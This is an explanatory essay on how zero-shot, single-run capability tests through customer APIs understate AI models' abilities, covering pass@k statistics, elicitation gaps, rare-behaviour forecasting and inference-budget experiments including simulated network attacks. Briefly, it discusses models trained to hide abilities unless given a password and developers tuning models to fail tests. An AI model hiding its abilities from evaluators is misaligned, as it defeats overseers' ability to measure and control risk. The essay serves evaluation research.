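# Why zero-shot, single-run tests through customer API access understate what highly capable AI models can do

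## What a customer-style evaluation measures

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks and report the share it solves as a score. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models and advises governments on testing, notes in *The Evals Gap* (2024) that by 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each written a safety policy that ties a model's release to evaluation results. A low score on a hacking test, for example, can help a model reach the public with lighter safeguards.

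Many evaluations use the simplest method available, in which the tester sends each question once, in plain words, through the interface that paying customers use. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new language model can find flaws in software. She writes 100 tasks, each of which shows the model a short program and asks for an input that would make the program reveal a password. She opens an ordinary paid account and sends the tasks through the model's public API (application programming interface, the channel by which other software sends requests to the model). Each task includes one line of instruction, and the model answers it once. A script tests each answer by running the program with it. 12 answers work, so she reports a score of 12%.

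The customer-style evaluation considered here is zero-shot, meaning the model sees no worked examples of the task before it answers. It is also single-run, so the model's one attempt at each task determines the result. The evaluator queries the released product through the customer API, with its safeguards, usage limits and any settings the company hides from customers.

Suppose she now reads the 88 failed answers. In 20 of them the model declines to help, because the request looks like hacking. Nine stop in mid-sentence at a length limit. Six contain the right input, wrapped in an explanation that the script cannot parse. The other 53 are simply wrong. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published guidelines in 2024 that sort failures of this kind:

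- Spurious failures have little to do with ability and have an easy fix that would work on almost any set of tasks. Refusals, formatting slips and bugs in the testing software belong here.
- Tradeoffs have an easy fix for the task at hand that may do harm on other tasks. One example is a model that checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget.
- "Real" failures have no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea.

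METR gives a failure the last label, "real", when it is unclear whether more effort would help. Weak tools can cause such a failure, as can a weak model, so even the 53 wrong answers do not establish what the model can do.

Elicitation means finding conditions under which a model shows an ability it has, such as better instructions, tools, more attempts or further training. If the evaluator obtains a version that does not refuse, raises the length limit and lets the model run code, and the model then solves 41 tasks, the elicitation gap is 29 percentage points. Her first result was then a false negative on those 29 tasks, because the model had the ability to solve them but failed to show it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use "false negative" for dangerous abilities that go undetected. They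 warn that when testers have only the commercial product, its guardrails can hide the model's true ceiling and its rate limits can keep them from collecting enough runs for a statistically sound result.

Papers seldom describe their settings, so it is hard to say how many published evaluations resemble the invented one. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026 that evaluate language models. Among those on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, only 21.2% of full texts disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. Roughly half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general from tests of particular models. Gringras and Salahshoor reran none of the tests, so their audit shows how little a reader can learn about the conditions behind a score, but not how many of the conclusions would change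 under different conditions.

### Capability and propensity

The 20 refusals reflect what the model tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. A task score reflects both. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports tests of four propensities, including risk aversion and a tendency to make claims beyond one's knowledge. When systems had similar capabilities but different propensities, their task performance differed in predictable ways. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a related distinction between competence, which is having a capability, and performance, which is successfully displaying it. The evaluator's readers will want to know about the model's competence, but she observed its performance.

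Competence also depends on conditions. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how well, "in specific conditions". Here, capability means what a model can do under some achievable set of conditions. Without the word "achievable", the definition would exclude nothing, because enough further training might teach a model almost anything. METR's guidelines set the limit at plausible amounts of enhancement after the main training. What is plausible depends on who is enhancing the model. A hobbyist can rewrite a prompt, whereas a well-funded group that has stolen the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can retrain the model.

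### The argument in steps

The case against reading 12% as the model's limit runs as follows.

1. A score belongs to a model together with the conditions of the test.
2. Default conditions are seldom the best ones for the task.
3. Other people can change the conditions. Users can rewrite prompts and add tools; the developer, or a thief who has the weights, can strip out safeguards and train the model further.
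4. So a low score under default conditions does not show that the ability is absent.

Step 1 is hard to dispute. In a companion study to its guidelines, METR (2024) ran the same model in several scaffolds, which are programs that give a model tools and let it act in several steps. The model did noticeably worse in two well-known open-source scaffolds than in METR's own very simple one.

Step 2 is an empirical claim, and the evidence for it in the same study is mixed. METR tested agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks. The raw model, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, succeeded about 5% of the time, and the version released in June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time. METR then improved the prompts and tools and added a second model to choose among candidate actions. This raised the success rate to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. METR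 tentatively concluded that large gains are hard to achieve once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent. It still expected substantial room for improvement. It lacked full access to the model, and it suspected that dangerous tasks might be less similar than its test tasks to what OpenAI had already optimised for. The models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. But the study does show that evaluators can't assume a large gap and have to measure it for the particular model and kind of task.

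Step 3 of METR's guidelines did the most to shape the field. In it, METR recommended measuring the ability a model would have after a moderate amount of enhancement, for three reasons. First, someone may modify the model, for instance if the developer publishes the weights, a thief steals them or an employee has access to them. Second, even if the weights are secure, many users will try many approaches, and it is hard to bound what clever prompting and tooling will achieve. Third, an outside evaluator may worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the particular test while keeping most of the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes this harder to do. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation using its own method, and it called the recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

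The idea has since entered regulation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to minimise under-elicitation and to match their elicitation to what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The matching requirement shows where step 3 stops applying. A firm that will run a model exactly as sold to answer customers' letters can learn what it needs by testing it that way. The default score misleads when someone uses it to judge how the model would perform for people who run it differently.

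### Why a success counts for more than a failure

In July 2020, soon after OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside users, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2020) reminded them: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." A model can do a task if it succeeds under at least one achievable set of conditions, so one success is enough to prove the ability. Proving that the model can't do the task would require showing that it fails under every such set, and the invented evaluator tried only one.

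The success has to be genuine, and METR's guidelines list ways it may not be. The model may have memorised a published solution, a bug may lead the marking program to accept a wrong answer, or a guess may have been lucky. If the evaluator had copied her 100 tasks from a website that also has the solutions, her 12% could overstate the model's ability.

In an early dispute over GPT-3, the critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis looked for questions the model would fail. They tested it through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game built on GPT-3, which changed the model's settings and cut the text it could see. Gwern reports that when Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 directly, it solved half of them. The game may not account for all of that improvement, because Marcus and Davis had kept the questions that went wrong, and a model whose answers vary between tries will get some of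 those right on a second try in any setting. Either way, the first failures on the questions it later solved did not show that GPT-3 was unable to answer them.

A failed test is some evidence that a model lacks an ability. Apollo Research repeats the maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, but concedes in a footnote that technically it is some evidence. Its strength depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability. If p is the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and d is the probability that the test would reveal it if it were there, then the probability after a failure is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd), ignoring false successes. Starting from even odds, a failure lowers the probability to about 9% if the test would catch the ability nine times in ten, but only to about 41% if it would catch it three times in ten.

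But evaluators rarely know d. Apollo Research wrote in 2024 that the field had no principled way to quantify "how hard we tried". METR suggested training a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, then checking whether the evaluation finds the ability without it. A failure is also stronger evidence of inability when the tester has varied the conditions and the result hasn't changed. Gwern gave GPT-3 a growing number of worked examples of a parity problem, which has the answer 0 or 1, and the probabilities the model assigned to the two answers stayed at almost exactly 50:50. That is much better evidence that GPT-3 couldn't learn the task from examples than a handful of wrong answers would have been, though it still concerns only one way of posing the problem.

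For these reasons, recent policy papers treat evaluation results as lower bounds. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a developer's own capability evaluation this way because an outsider with more computing power or a better scaffold may exceed its result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says the same of the worst behaviour found in a safety assessment, and infers that most such assessments tend to underestimate the worst case.

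### Whether the gap grows as models improve

The claim that understatement gets worse over time is separate from the argument so far, stronger than it, and does not follow from it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute) argues for a version of this claim, that tests that fix the amount of computation a model may use can increasingly understate what the best models do. The proposed explanation is that newer models gain more from a large amount of computation, so a low limit hides more of their ability.

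In 2024, Apollo Research used the term "evals gap" for a possible shortage of evaluations, in which rigorous statements about safety could come to require more and better evaluations than exist. It listed poor elicitation as only one of the causes. Apollo expected the shortage to grow because more capable models do more things, need more complicated tests and put the results under more commercial pressure. This could happen even if every existing test elicited a model's full capabilities. Gringras and Salahshoor describe the "evals gap" as the difference between what models can show and what they show to a naive tester, but that is the elicitation gap.

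There are also reasons to expect parts of the elicitation gap to shrink. Gwern found that GPT-2 needed further training before it would stay on a task, while GPT-3 would often do what was wanted if simply asked. If later models respond even better to plain requests, the penalty for a plain prompt should fall, even if the penalty for a small budget doesn't. However, a model that solves 90% of a test by default can gain at most ten points from better elicitation, so the gap measured on that test will close as models improve, even if it is widening on harder problems.

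A fair test of the stronger claim would give successive models the same tasks, once under default conditions and once under better ones, with tasks hard enough to keep scores below the maximum. McFadyen and colleagues come close to this for computing budgets, testing three successive releases from Anthropic and three from OpenAI with the same prompts, scaffold and limits. Extra attempts, better prompts, removed safeguards and further training each need their own comparison.

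## One attempt against many

A language model may give different answers to the same question. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. These steps repeat until the answer is complete. A different draw near the start can lead to a different line of reasoning and a different result. On a long task with tools, the model's early choices also determine what information it receives next, so two runs can turn out very different.

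Below, p is the model's chance of solving a particular task in one attempt, also called pass@1. A single run shows only success or failure, whereas p can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

The temperature setting controls how strongly sampling favours the likeliest tokens. At zero the software always takes the likeliest one, so evaluators who want repeatable scores may be tempted to use it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against using temperature for that purpose. For example, if a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from one third to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions, it averages 67% under normal sampling. At temperature zero it always gives the likelier answer, and its score rises to 75%. But if the model had a 30% chance of answering another true-or-false question correctly under normal sampling, it would get that question wrong every time at temperature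 zero, and retries couldn't reveal the 30% chance.

### How noisy a single-run score is

The hypothetical evaluator's score of 12%, from one attempt at each of 100 tasks, is an unbiased estimate of average pass@1 on tasks of that kind. If she repeated the test many times with fresh tasks, her scores would average out to the true figure, but any one score may be several percentage points off. For tasks marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of tasks. Her standard error is 3.2 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either side) runs from about 6% to 18%.

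Miller splits this noise into two parts. One comes from which questions happen to be in the test, the other from the luck of the draw when the model answers them, and only the second shrinks when the evaluator runs each question again. In his worked example, where p varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a second run per question cuts the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. An evaluator who only wants a precise average should therefore run each question a few times and then spend her money on more questions. (For one-token answers she can remove the second part altogether by reading the token probabilities, if the interface shows them.)

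The formula assumes that questions are independent, but many tests group them. A reading test may have several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage will probably get more than one of them wrong. When Miller allowed for this grouping on DROP, a reading test of this type, the standard error for an Anthropic model tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Hacking tests can have the same structure. *CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) gives each model one five-step attempt at each of 171 subtasks cut from 40 challenges, and reports a score of 29.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. The margin of error would be about 7 points either way if the subtasks were independent, and about 14 if all the subtasks of a challenge succeeded or failed together.

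Such margins are often wider than the differences people want to measure. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing evaluations, two runs of one model on the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, a test needs about 970 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points.

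### What retries add

Even an exact average wouldn't show what the model could do with more attempts. Suppose one model solves the same 12 of the evaluator's 100 tasks every time and never solves the other 88, while a second model has a 12% chance on every task. Both average 12% on a single run. With ten attempts at each task, the first model still solves 12 tasks and the second solves about 72. Any model with a true average of 12% falls somewhere between these two, and one run per task isn't enough to tell where it falls.

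If attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

By the same reasoning, if a model fails all n attempts, the 95% upper bound on its chance of success per attempt, p, is the value at which n straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success if p = 5% | Chance of at least one success if p = 30% | 95% upper bound on p if all attempts fail |
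|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% | 95% |
| 3 | 14% | 66% | 63% |
| 5 | 23% | 83% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 97% | 26% |
| 60 | 95% | over 99.9% | 5% |

One failed attempt at a task is compatible with almost any level of ability at it. Even ten failures in ten attempts don't rule out a success rate of one in four.

To estimate pass@k from data, an evaluator makes n attempts at a task, with n at least as large as k, and counts c successes. The obvious method is to put the observed rate c/n into the formula in place of p. That gives answers that are too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed. The reason is that pass@k rises steeply at low p and then flattens, so overestimating p by some amount adds less to the result than underestimating it by the same amount takes away. The paper's unbiased estimator is

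1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts, picked at random from the n on record, are all failures. With three successes in ten attempts, the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or 71%, against 66% from the obvious method. The estimator works well when averaged over many tasks but can look absurd for one. From the same ten attempts it puts pass@8 at 100%, because eight attempts can't all come from seven failures.

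### Three completions in ten

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview 10 times on a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of the 10 attempts and that no model had finished it before.

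If the true completion rate is 30%, an evaluator who ran the simulation once would have a 70% chance of missing the ability. Three runs would lower that chance to 34%, and ten runs would lower it to 3%. But three completions in ten runs are compatible with any true rate from about 7% to 65%. At 7%, AISI would have had about an even chance of seeing no completions in its ten runs.

The other models' failures call for similar caution. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, also had ten runs and completed none, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. Several others had only five runs at the full length, which raises the bound to 45%. On completions alone, AISI could not have been confident that Mythos Preview was the better attacker. It had more evidence because it also counted steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32, and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Partial scores keep some of the information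 that a pass-or-fail result loses. An evaluator who saw a single run reach step 22 would have good reason to try again.

The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. Two versions with identical ability would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time, so the increase alone is weak evidence of improvement. The newer version also finished a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that makes real improvement more likely. For its larger collection of shorter hacking tasks, AISI calculates uncertainty by resampling both the tasks and the runs, which accounts for both sources of noise that Miller separates.

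Evaluators also have to guard against flukes, which makes rare abilities harder to find. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times under each set of conditions and counted it as "unlocked" only if the model solved it at least twice. A task that the model solves 30% of the time would meet this threshold in 47% of cases, and one that it solves 5% of the time would do so in about 2%. The rule is reasonable for comparing generations of models but would be a poor way to look for a rare and dangerous ability.

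Their results bear on the claim that understatement grows as models improve. On five of six benchmarks, newer models solved their unlocked tasks more consistently than older ones did. As p for a task approaches 1, a single run becomes enough, so single runs understate ability less on tasks that were already within reach. But the newer models also unlocked more tasks on all six benchmarks, and on some benchmarks the gains were concentrated on the harder tasks. Single runs may therefore still mislead evaluators about tasks at the edge of a model's ability, even as they become accurate about the rest.

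### Thousands of attempts

How much retries raise a benchmark score depends on how many of its tasks the model has a small but non-zero chance of solving on each attempt. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found many such tasks by sampling models up to 10,000 times per problem and measuring coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time fixed 43% with one. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. These models are long out of date, and current ones would solve many of the same problems on the first attempt, but a low first-attempt score on a harder test could still hide many tasks that they would solve with more attempts.

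Retries did not always help. Eight Pythia models each made 10,000 attempts at every programming problem and solved none. By the formula above, that many failures put p below 0.03% for each problem, which is about as close to evidence of inability as sampling can get, at least for that prompt and set-up. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training included too little code.

Many attempts can also reward guessing. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000 on a set of mathematics problems. The marking program checks only the final answer, and a short numerical answer may well turn up by chance in that many tries. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers and found over 90% of it sound, but those answers came from a much stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on easier problems.

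Few evaluators can run 10,000 attempts per task, so researchers have tried to predict the results of many attempts from a few. The most common approach fits a power law to pass@k at small k and extends the curve. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) identifies several faults in this approach. The points on the curve all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much noisier than others. The curve may not follow a power law, and even if it does, the part that determines its shape at large k may not be visible at small k.

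One method uses beta distributions to estimate how p, the chance of solving a task in a single attempt, varies across tasks. It then calculates pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, from that estimate. A hundred attempts will almost certainly solve a task whether its p is 25% or 75%, so the gains at large k come almost entirely from tasks with p near zero. The method therefore spends more attempts on the hardest tasks. When checked against results from 10,000 real attempts per problem, its predictions were as good as or better than those of older methods in every setting tested.

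Kazdan and colleagues assume that p is above zero for every task, so their curve must approach 100% as k grows. Their method can predict how quickly rare successes will accumulate, but safety testers can't use it to establish that a task is beyond the model.

### Behaviours too rare to appear in a test

A developer about to release a model faces the same problem on a larger scale. Its tests may contain a thousand prompts, while the public will send billions. If each prompt has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, a test of 100 prompts will almost certainly find none, but 10,000 prompts will produce at least one 63% of the time.

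Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast such events. They start from what they call the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces the behaviour in question. It is p again, applied to a prompt and a behaviour in place of a task and a solution. Most prompts have a negligible elicitation probability, and much of the risk often comes from a few that have a high one. The forecast therefore concerns the extremes:

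1. Measure the elicitation probability of each prompt in a small test set.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest.
3. Plot these scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and record temperatures, gives reasons to expect a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release, and read off the probability for the worst of them.

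To test the method, the researchers had a model write prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% would cover anything from 0.1% to 10%, but a test that reports zero harmful answers gives no forecast.

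In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues computed the probability of one specified harmful text, which takes much less computation than sampling and checking answers. A smaller experiment with sampled answers also gave accurate forecasts. The main weakness is that the forecast assumes the public will send more prompts of the same kinds as those in the test set, but people trying to break a model adjust their prompts when one fails. The forecast is also based on only ten prompts, so it can change with the choice of test set. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a technique that estimates very small elicitation probabilities directly and could supply better inputs to the forecast. It uses the model's internal activations, which ordinary customers can't see.

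### When pass@k flatters a model

A high pass@k means that at least one of the k attempts is usually right, but the user still has to find it. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% of a set of mathematics problems at least once in 100 attempts, and 98.44% in 10,000. They also tried selecting the right answers automatically, by taking the most common answer or by having a second model score each one. With the best of these methods, a user would have got the right answer to 40.50% of the problems from 100 attempts and only 41.41% from 10,000.

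McFadyen and colleagues found a milder form of the problem. They normally gave credit if any answer submitted during a run was correct. When they counted only the first or only the last answer, which they consider arguably closer to real use, scores fell on most benchmarks. Scores fell most on a set of medical questions, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They did not fall on a software benchmark, because models that found a correct answer kept it.

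So pass@k measures usable ability where something outside the model can check whether an attempt succeeded. A proof checker can do this for formal mathematics, and a hacker knows when he has got into a system. Software tests are less dependable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the bug-fixing problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution, although removing those problems barely changed their findings. Test errors matter more as attempts are repeated. If each attempt has a 1 in 200 chance of producing a bad solution that the test accepts, 250 attempts will produce at least one such solution about 71% of the time.

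Pass@k is also the right measure where one success is enough and failures have few consequences. The AISI simulation meets both conditions, but a real network might not. AISI notes that its simulated networks had no active defenders and imposed no penalty on the model for setting off alarms. Against a defended company, a failed first attempt might alert the security team and make the second less likely to succeed. The attempts would then no longer be independent, and the formula would overstate the attacker's chances. It could also understate them, because an attacker can learn from each failure and change tactics.

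When a firm uses a model to answer customers' letters, repeated success matters more than a single success. A model that gets each letter right 90% of the time will get ten in a row right only 35% of the time, and the firm can use the best of ten drafts only if an employee reads them all.

Dangerous instructions fall somewhere between these cases. If a model gives a correct recipe for a poison once in a hundred answers, a novice can't tell it from the 99 wrong ones without trying them. A trained chemist might spot it at once. The same pass@100 score therefore reflects a different amount of help for each, so an evaluator has to decide which kind of user the test is about before choosing k.

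## How the computing budget of a test limits the score

A long attempt can fail because the model gets the task wrong or because the testing software stops it before it finishes. Most scores count both as failures.

A model works through a long task in turns, and in each turn it reads the whole record of the task so far, reasons about what to do next and issues a command, such as running a program or opening a file. The scaffold carries out the command and adds the result to the record. The inference budget is how much computation the model may spend on the task. If the evaluator counts everything the model reads and writes against this budget, each turn uses more of it than the last. Suppose every turn adds 2,000 tokens to the record. After 50 turns the record is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has used about 2.5 million tokens by rereading it. Doubling the budget to 5 million would allow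 about 70 turns, not 100. Real runs follow a similar pattern. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering test, McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 50 turns use about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns use about 16 million.

Evaluators cap tokens, turns, time or money to keep tests affordable and comparable. A turn limit penalises a model that works in small steps, a time limit penalises one that runs slowly, and a spending limit penalises one with a high price per token. A model may be one command away from the answer when it reaches any of these limits, and a script that checks only for a correct answer will record a failure.

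Models run out of budget first on the longest tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the time a skilled person would need for each of 289 software and hacking tasks with the fewest tokens any tested model had used to solve it. A task that takes a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens, though with a lot of scatter. No model completed the 32-step simulated network attack until AISI allowed it at least 30 million tokens.

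Readers often can't tell whether a limit of this kind affected a published score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 benchmark papers, developers' reports and leaderboards. Of these, 42 didn't report a token limit, 47 didn't report a time limit and 57 didn't report a turn limit.

### The AI Security Institute's experiment

To measure how much such limits hide, McFadyen and colleagues tested six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted tasks from five benchmarks:

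- TerminalBench, with 86 jobs to carry out by typing commands to a computer.
- SWE-Bench Pro, from which they took 100 software-engineering problems.
- FrontierMath, from which they took 12 expert-level mathematics problems.
- Humanity's Last Exam, from which they took 100 specialist questions across many fields, leaving out multiple-choice questions that a model could get right by guessing repeatedly.
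- HealthBench, from which they took 100 difficult medical conversations. A second model marks the answers against a list of points written by doctors.

The analysis also includes earlier AISI results from two hacking tests, which bring the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks, though not every model took every test. One hacking test is a set of 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, and the other is the 32-step network attack.

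Each of a model's five runs at a task had a budget of 5 million to 100 million tokens. In the main experiment, the budgets were 10 to 1,000 times the benchmarks' defaults. The record of a run that long would not fit in a model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once. So whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier turns with a summary that the model wrote.

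The models could also submit up to 999 answers per run. After each one, a message invited the model to refine its answer or try a different approach. If a model submitted three or more equivalent answers in a row, the software ended the run.

In half of the main runs, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the other half, it received oracle feedback, which showed whether each answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. With oracle feedback, a run stopped after a fully correct answer. The hacking tests used only oracle feedback.

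McFadyen and colleagues kept these methods simple and used the same ones throughout because they wanted a lower bound on what extra computation can add, rather than the highest possible score on each benchmark.

### What the larger budgets added

The table shows the average gain in score, in percentage points, from raising the usual published limit to the limit in the experiment. The ± figures show the variation across models. Where published limits cover a range, the gain is measured from the top of the range.

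| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the experiment | Average gain | With oracle feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 15.5 | 8.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| TerminalBench | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
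| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software tests depend on the starting budget. TerminalBench sets a separate time limit for each task, and the 7.3 million tokens correspond to the longest limit, 3.3 hours. The median limit is 15 minutes, so most tasks normally get far less. When AISI raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens, performance on the two software tests rose by about 25%. An evaluator who already allows 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro would gain little from allowing more, but one who stops at 50 turns may considerably understate what the model can do.

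On HealthBench, by contrast, raising the small usual limit more than 600-fold added almost nothing to the score. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an attack. A model giving medical advice in a conversation can't check its answers this way. McFadyen and colleagues list other possible reasons for the small gain, including a scaffold that doesn't suit the test and a marking model that can't recognise better answers.

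The capture-the-flag tasks show the largest effect of raising a budget that already looked generous. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, saw similar late successes in its own tasks when it allowed 1,000 turns. At 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive one, but the cost adds up when such runs are repeated over many tasks.

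### How to read a curve of success against tokens

Evaluators can use a single long run to work out the result for every smaller budget. If a model first submits a correct answer after 3 million tokens, the run would have failed at a limit of 2 million and succeeded at 4 million. Evaluators can therefore plot the share of runs that succeed within each budget. This assumes that the model would have behaved the same way under a smaller limit, which may be wrong if it can track how much budget it has left.

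Graphs of score against computing budget normally use a logarithmic budget axis, where equal distances multiply the budget by the same amount. On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points, so the curve is roughly a straight line. Each further gain of that size therefore takes about twice as much additional computing as the one before.

The right-hand end of the curve matters most. If the curve is still rising there, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model would achieve with more computation. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope over the last doubling:

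slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and anything below 1 counts as flat. A score that rises from 60.0% to 60.2% in the last doubling of tokens has a slope of 0.7, so it is flat. A score that rises from 60% to 61% has a slope of 3.3, so the evaluator stopped too early to see the limit.

By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models that took the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, every model's score leveled off before 16,000 tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, no model's score leveled off within the usual 64,000 tokens, but without feedback, five of the six did so before 5 million. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

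A flat curve is harder to interpret. On the 32-step attack, both the oldest and the newest model levelled off. The oldest apparently could get no further, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off at a high average number of steps. A curve can also flatten because of another limit in the test. Without feedback, between 92% and 100% of runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept submitting equivalent answers. Those models had budget left, and a scaffold that pushed them towards a different approach might have improved their results. On TerminalBench, by contrast, 34% of the runs without feedback used up all 10 million tokens.

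### Feedback and the division of the budget

Repeated submission raised scores on all five main benchmarks, with gains ranging from 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Oracle feedback made a large difference only on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Feedback made no significant difference on the other three benchmarks.

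As with retries, a score that depends on feedback reflects usable ability only if the user can check the answers. Someone who asks a specialist question from Humanity's Last Exam normally can't. For that user, the 8-point gain without feedback in the table is a better measure of what the model can provide than the 15-point gain with feedback, though even the 8-point gain counts correct answers that the model later replaced.

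The same budget can also be used for one long run or several shorter ones, though splitting it doesn't help if every run is too short to reach a solution. When McFadyen and colleagues divided each benchmark's full budget among ten runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded, the score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, it rose by less than 3 points, and only when the total budget was close to the maximum.

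Splitting raised the HealthBench score most, from 50% to 78%, but part of the gain may be measurement error. The marking model's scores varied widely around those of two stronger models, and 17% of answers scored at least 0.2 too high on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out because they are too low as often as too high, but that holds only for an average, not when one success in ten attempts is enough.

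### Do fixed budgets hide more of newer models?

Newer models reached higher scores at the largest budgets on most of the benchmarks. A small budget understates them more than it does older models only if the gap between their small-budget and large-budget scores is also wider. It may not be, because a better model may also score higher at the small budget.

The closest measure in the experiment is how many points a model gains per tenfold increase in tokens, from the budget at which it first solves 5% of tasks until its score levels off. McFadyen and colleagues compared this gain with the models' release dates using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if every newer model gains more than every older one and 0 if there is no relationship. The correlation was 0.94 for the capture-the-flag tasks, 0.60 for both FrontierMath and TerminalBench, 0.20 for SWE-Bench Pro, 0.07 for Humanity's Last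 Exam and −0.07 for HealthBench.

The claim therefore has strong support for hacking, some support for mathematics and command-line work, and almost none for the rest. The figures for mathematics and command-line work are uncertain because, with six models, chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.6 or higher about 7% of the time. The FrontierMath result also comes from only 12 problems, which are public, so newer models may have seen some of them in training.

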